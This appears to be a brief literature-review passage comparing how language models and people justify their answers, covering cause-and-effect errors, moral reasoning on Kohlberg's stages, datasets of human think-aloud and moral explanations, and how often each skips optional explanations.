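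Models can struggle with the same questions as people without giving similar reasons. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday cause and effect and found similar patterns of error. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces also helped predict how accurately people answered individual items. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes and justified them. Together with the experiments on choice blindness, this is a reminder that comparing a model's reasons with human ones can show how similar they are, but not whether they accurately describe what caused the model's answer.

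On moral questions, models' reasons sound more principled than most people's. Kasat and colleagues placed 86% of the models' justifications in Kohlberg's two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. The exact gap between models and people is uncertain because the human figures are rounded norms from earlier research, not answers to the same prompts.

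Two collections of human explanations would allow closer comparisons. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) contains 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people, along with traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems, which have correct answers. For opinions, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) sorts 2,769 written explanations of moral judgements into six categories: moral conviction, lived experience, fairness, harm, context, and no real reason.

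Explanations in the moral study were optional, and people gave none for 36% of their judgements. In Kuric and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered every optional question, while people skipped them when they had nothing to add. Requiring a reason for every answer hides this difference, because people with nothing to say must also write something.
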